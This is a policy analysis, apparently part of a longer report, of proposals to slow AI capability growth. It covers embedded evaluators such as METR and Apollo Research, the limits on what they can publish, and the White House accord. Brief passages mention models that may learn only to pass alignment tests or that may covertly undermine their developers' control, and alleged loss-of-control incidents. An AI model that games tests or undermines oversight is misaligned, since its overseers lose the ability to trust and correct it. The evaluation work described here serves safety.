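On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that developers first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate their pace with each other, and finally seek cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop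 the tools needed for pacing.

A company gives up almost nothing by making these endorsements, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. A developer willing to slow down only if its rivals did would behave this way before they had agreed to anything, but so would a hypocritical one that only wanted its rivals to slow down. The two would differ only after an agreement, when the hypocritical developer would look for ways to continue instead of slowing down.

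An agreement would also need something that outsiders could measure. Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" commitments is premature. Companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might resist human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Speed is probably easier to measure than safety, but METR's wide range shows that it is not easy either.

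### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan has progressed the most. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models in training and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Such evaluators could show rivals whether a developer was keeping its commitments before its products provided any evidence. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, became the first partner on 18 September, although the two companies had not yet settled what it would see or how it would report.

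METR followed on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

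OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines both companies' plans with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
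|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Early stage, with details unsettled |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months |
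| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has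 not approved in advance.

The topics assessors examine matter as much as their access in judging a developer's restraint. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may find dangerous behaviour in its models, but a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why broad and continuing access matters. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. An evaluator with a short contract and a fixed list of documents could easily have missed those gaps.

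### What evaluators may tell rivals

Developers have tried to stop evaluators from passing useful information to rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, but Anthropic's position apparently softened within days. Anthropic disputed that this description fitted all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

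Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. It also separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a "cool off" period for evaluators.

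METR had its own precautions before these agreements. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they refer to those models only by codename. The fear of leaks has some basis, as METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

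Rivals learn only what evaluators publish after the developer has removed anything it considers too sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

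Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. This argument is reasonable if rivals are racing, and it resembles the earlier case for inspectors who report only whether a developer is complying. A rival in a pacing agreement needs to know how fast Anthropic is advancing, but not which methods it is using to do so.

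METR's estimate might be precise enough for that purpose. Suppose two developers agreed to slow down to 1.5 times the old rate, and an evaluator measured their speed with the same relative uncertainty as METR (treating the range of 1.3 to 3 as a 90% interval). If the evaluator raised an alarm whenever its estimate exceeded 1.9, it would falsely flag a developer that kept to the agreement 18% of the time and catch one that secretly advanced at twice the old rate 58% of the time.

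With the chicken payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 18% requires a true-detection rate of at least 46%, so this evaluator could sustain restraint. A developer that exceeded the agreed speed by 10% would trigger an alarm 29% of the time, too rarely to deter it if it still gained as much as the table assumes. The calculation also requires a new measurement every round, and METR used about 11 weeks of internal data for one estimate at one company.

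Comparing companies would be harder still. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle measure both by the same standard. But if a developer isolates its evaluators from everyone who works with its rivals, nobody can make the comparison. Separate teams might solve this by sending a few agreed figures to a common referee. OpenAI took a smaller step when it published data on its models' perplexity (how well they predict text) over time, which thezvi called an excellent sign.

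Evaluators also have reasons to be careful about what they publish. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack but acknowledged that their drafting and redactions took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers have given it access and computing credits. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company considers pooled or government funding better.

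These arrangements give rivals more information than they had in 2025, but still only in summary and after a delay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. The third condition matters most for reputation, because a developer's willingness to admit evaluators is not strong evidence of restraint if it can ignore a bad finding without consequence.

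### The White House accord

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work. Trump called it "morally binding". It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The accord creates an expectation that every signatory will have outside evaluators, so a signatory without them is more noticeable, but it does not by itself let rivals observe anything new. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI did so when it announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These mentions don't show that the accord caused either arrangement, because both chief executives had promised embedded evaluators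 more than two weeks before they signed it.

OpenAI's obligation may have become easier to meet when the accord replaced Altman's promise as the standard. thezvi reads OpenAI's four assessments as plausibly satisfying the accord but clearly falling short of the employee-level access Altman promised. A vague joint commitment can weaken a more precise individual one, because a company that meets only the vague one can truthfully claim to have kept its word.

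Court cases may reveal more than the accord does. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case makes internal documents public, OpenAI's rivals could learn much from them, though probably long after the events. Lawsuits can also discourage developers from writing down the doubts that evaluators most want to see.

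Another problem is that the arrangements in the table involve only two developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI held back while a third developer was known to press on, they could become less willing to keep holding back, because their restraint might no longer prevent the harm.

### Publicity and protection from competitors

Critics have long suspected that developers call their models dangerous to advertise them. This fits GPT-2 and Mythos Preview fairly well, since both announcements drew attention to what the models could do, but it does not fit Claude, which Anthropic held back in 2022 without announcing it. Publicity also does not prove that the danger was invented. The Decoder describes Mythos Preview as having disrupted the global cybersecurity landscape, which would make restricting it sensible whether or not the restriction also impressed investors.

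A second criticism is that restraint protects companies that are already ahead. In June 2026 Amodei cited Mythos Preview when he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

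Amodei responds that the laws Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply certain provisions only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that these exemptions free them from the cost of compliance. For example, a small company might have to meet the same standards because its larger customers or suppliers demand it.

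In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the commentator saanyaojha offers a different defence, that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and continued to make them after Anthropic took the lead. This is better evidence of sincerity than a position he adopted only once ahead, but it is not conclusive, because self-interest could explain his support in both periods. A developer that is behind gains time from a slowdown, and one that is ahead may gain protection from rules.

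The theory suggests that a firm can be sincere about pacing while acting in its own interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace because they profit from avoiding a disaster, and an agreement is more likely to last if it is profitable for its members. The same was true of the cartels in Green and Porter's model, though, and a pacing agreement would also limit competition. Whether the agreement served the public would depend on how much danger it removed and what customers lost by waiting.

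The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that wanted protection from competitors would keep its own pace and support rules that burden entrants, while one that wanted to reduce the danger would accept limits on itself. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It has let in evaluators whose findings it cannot veto, and it supports exemptions for smaller companies. But it has also dropped its pledge to pause, and METR found it speeding up while it was preparing for what could be the largest public share offering ever.
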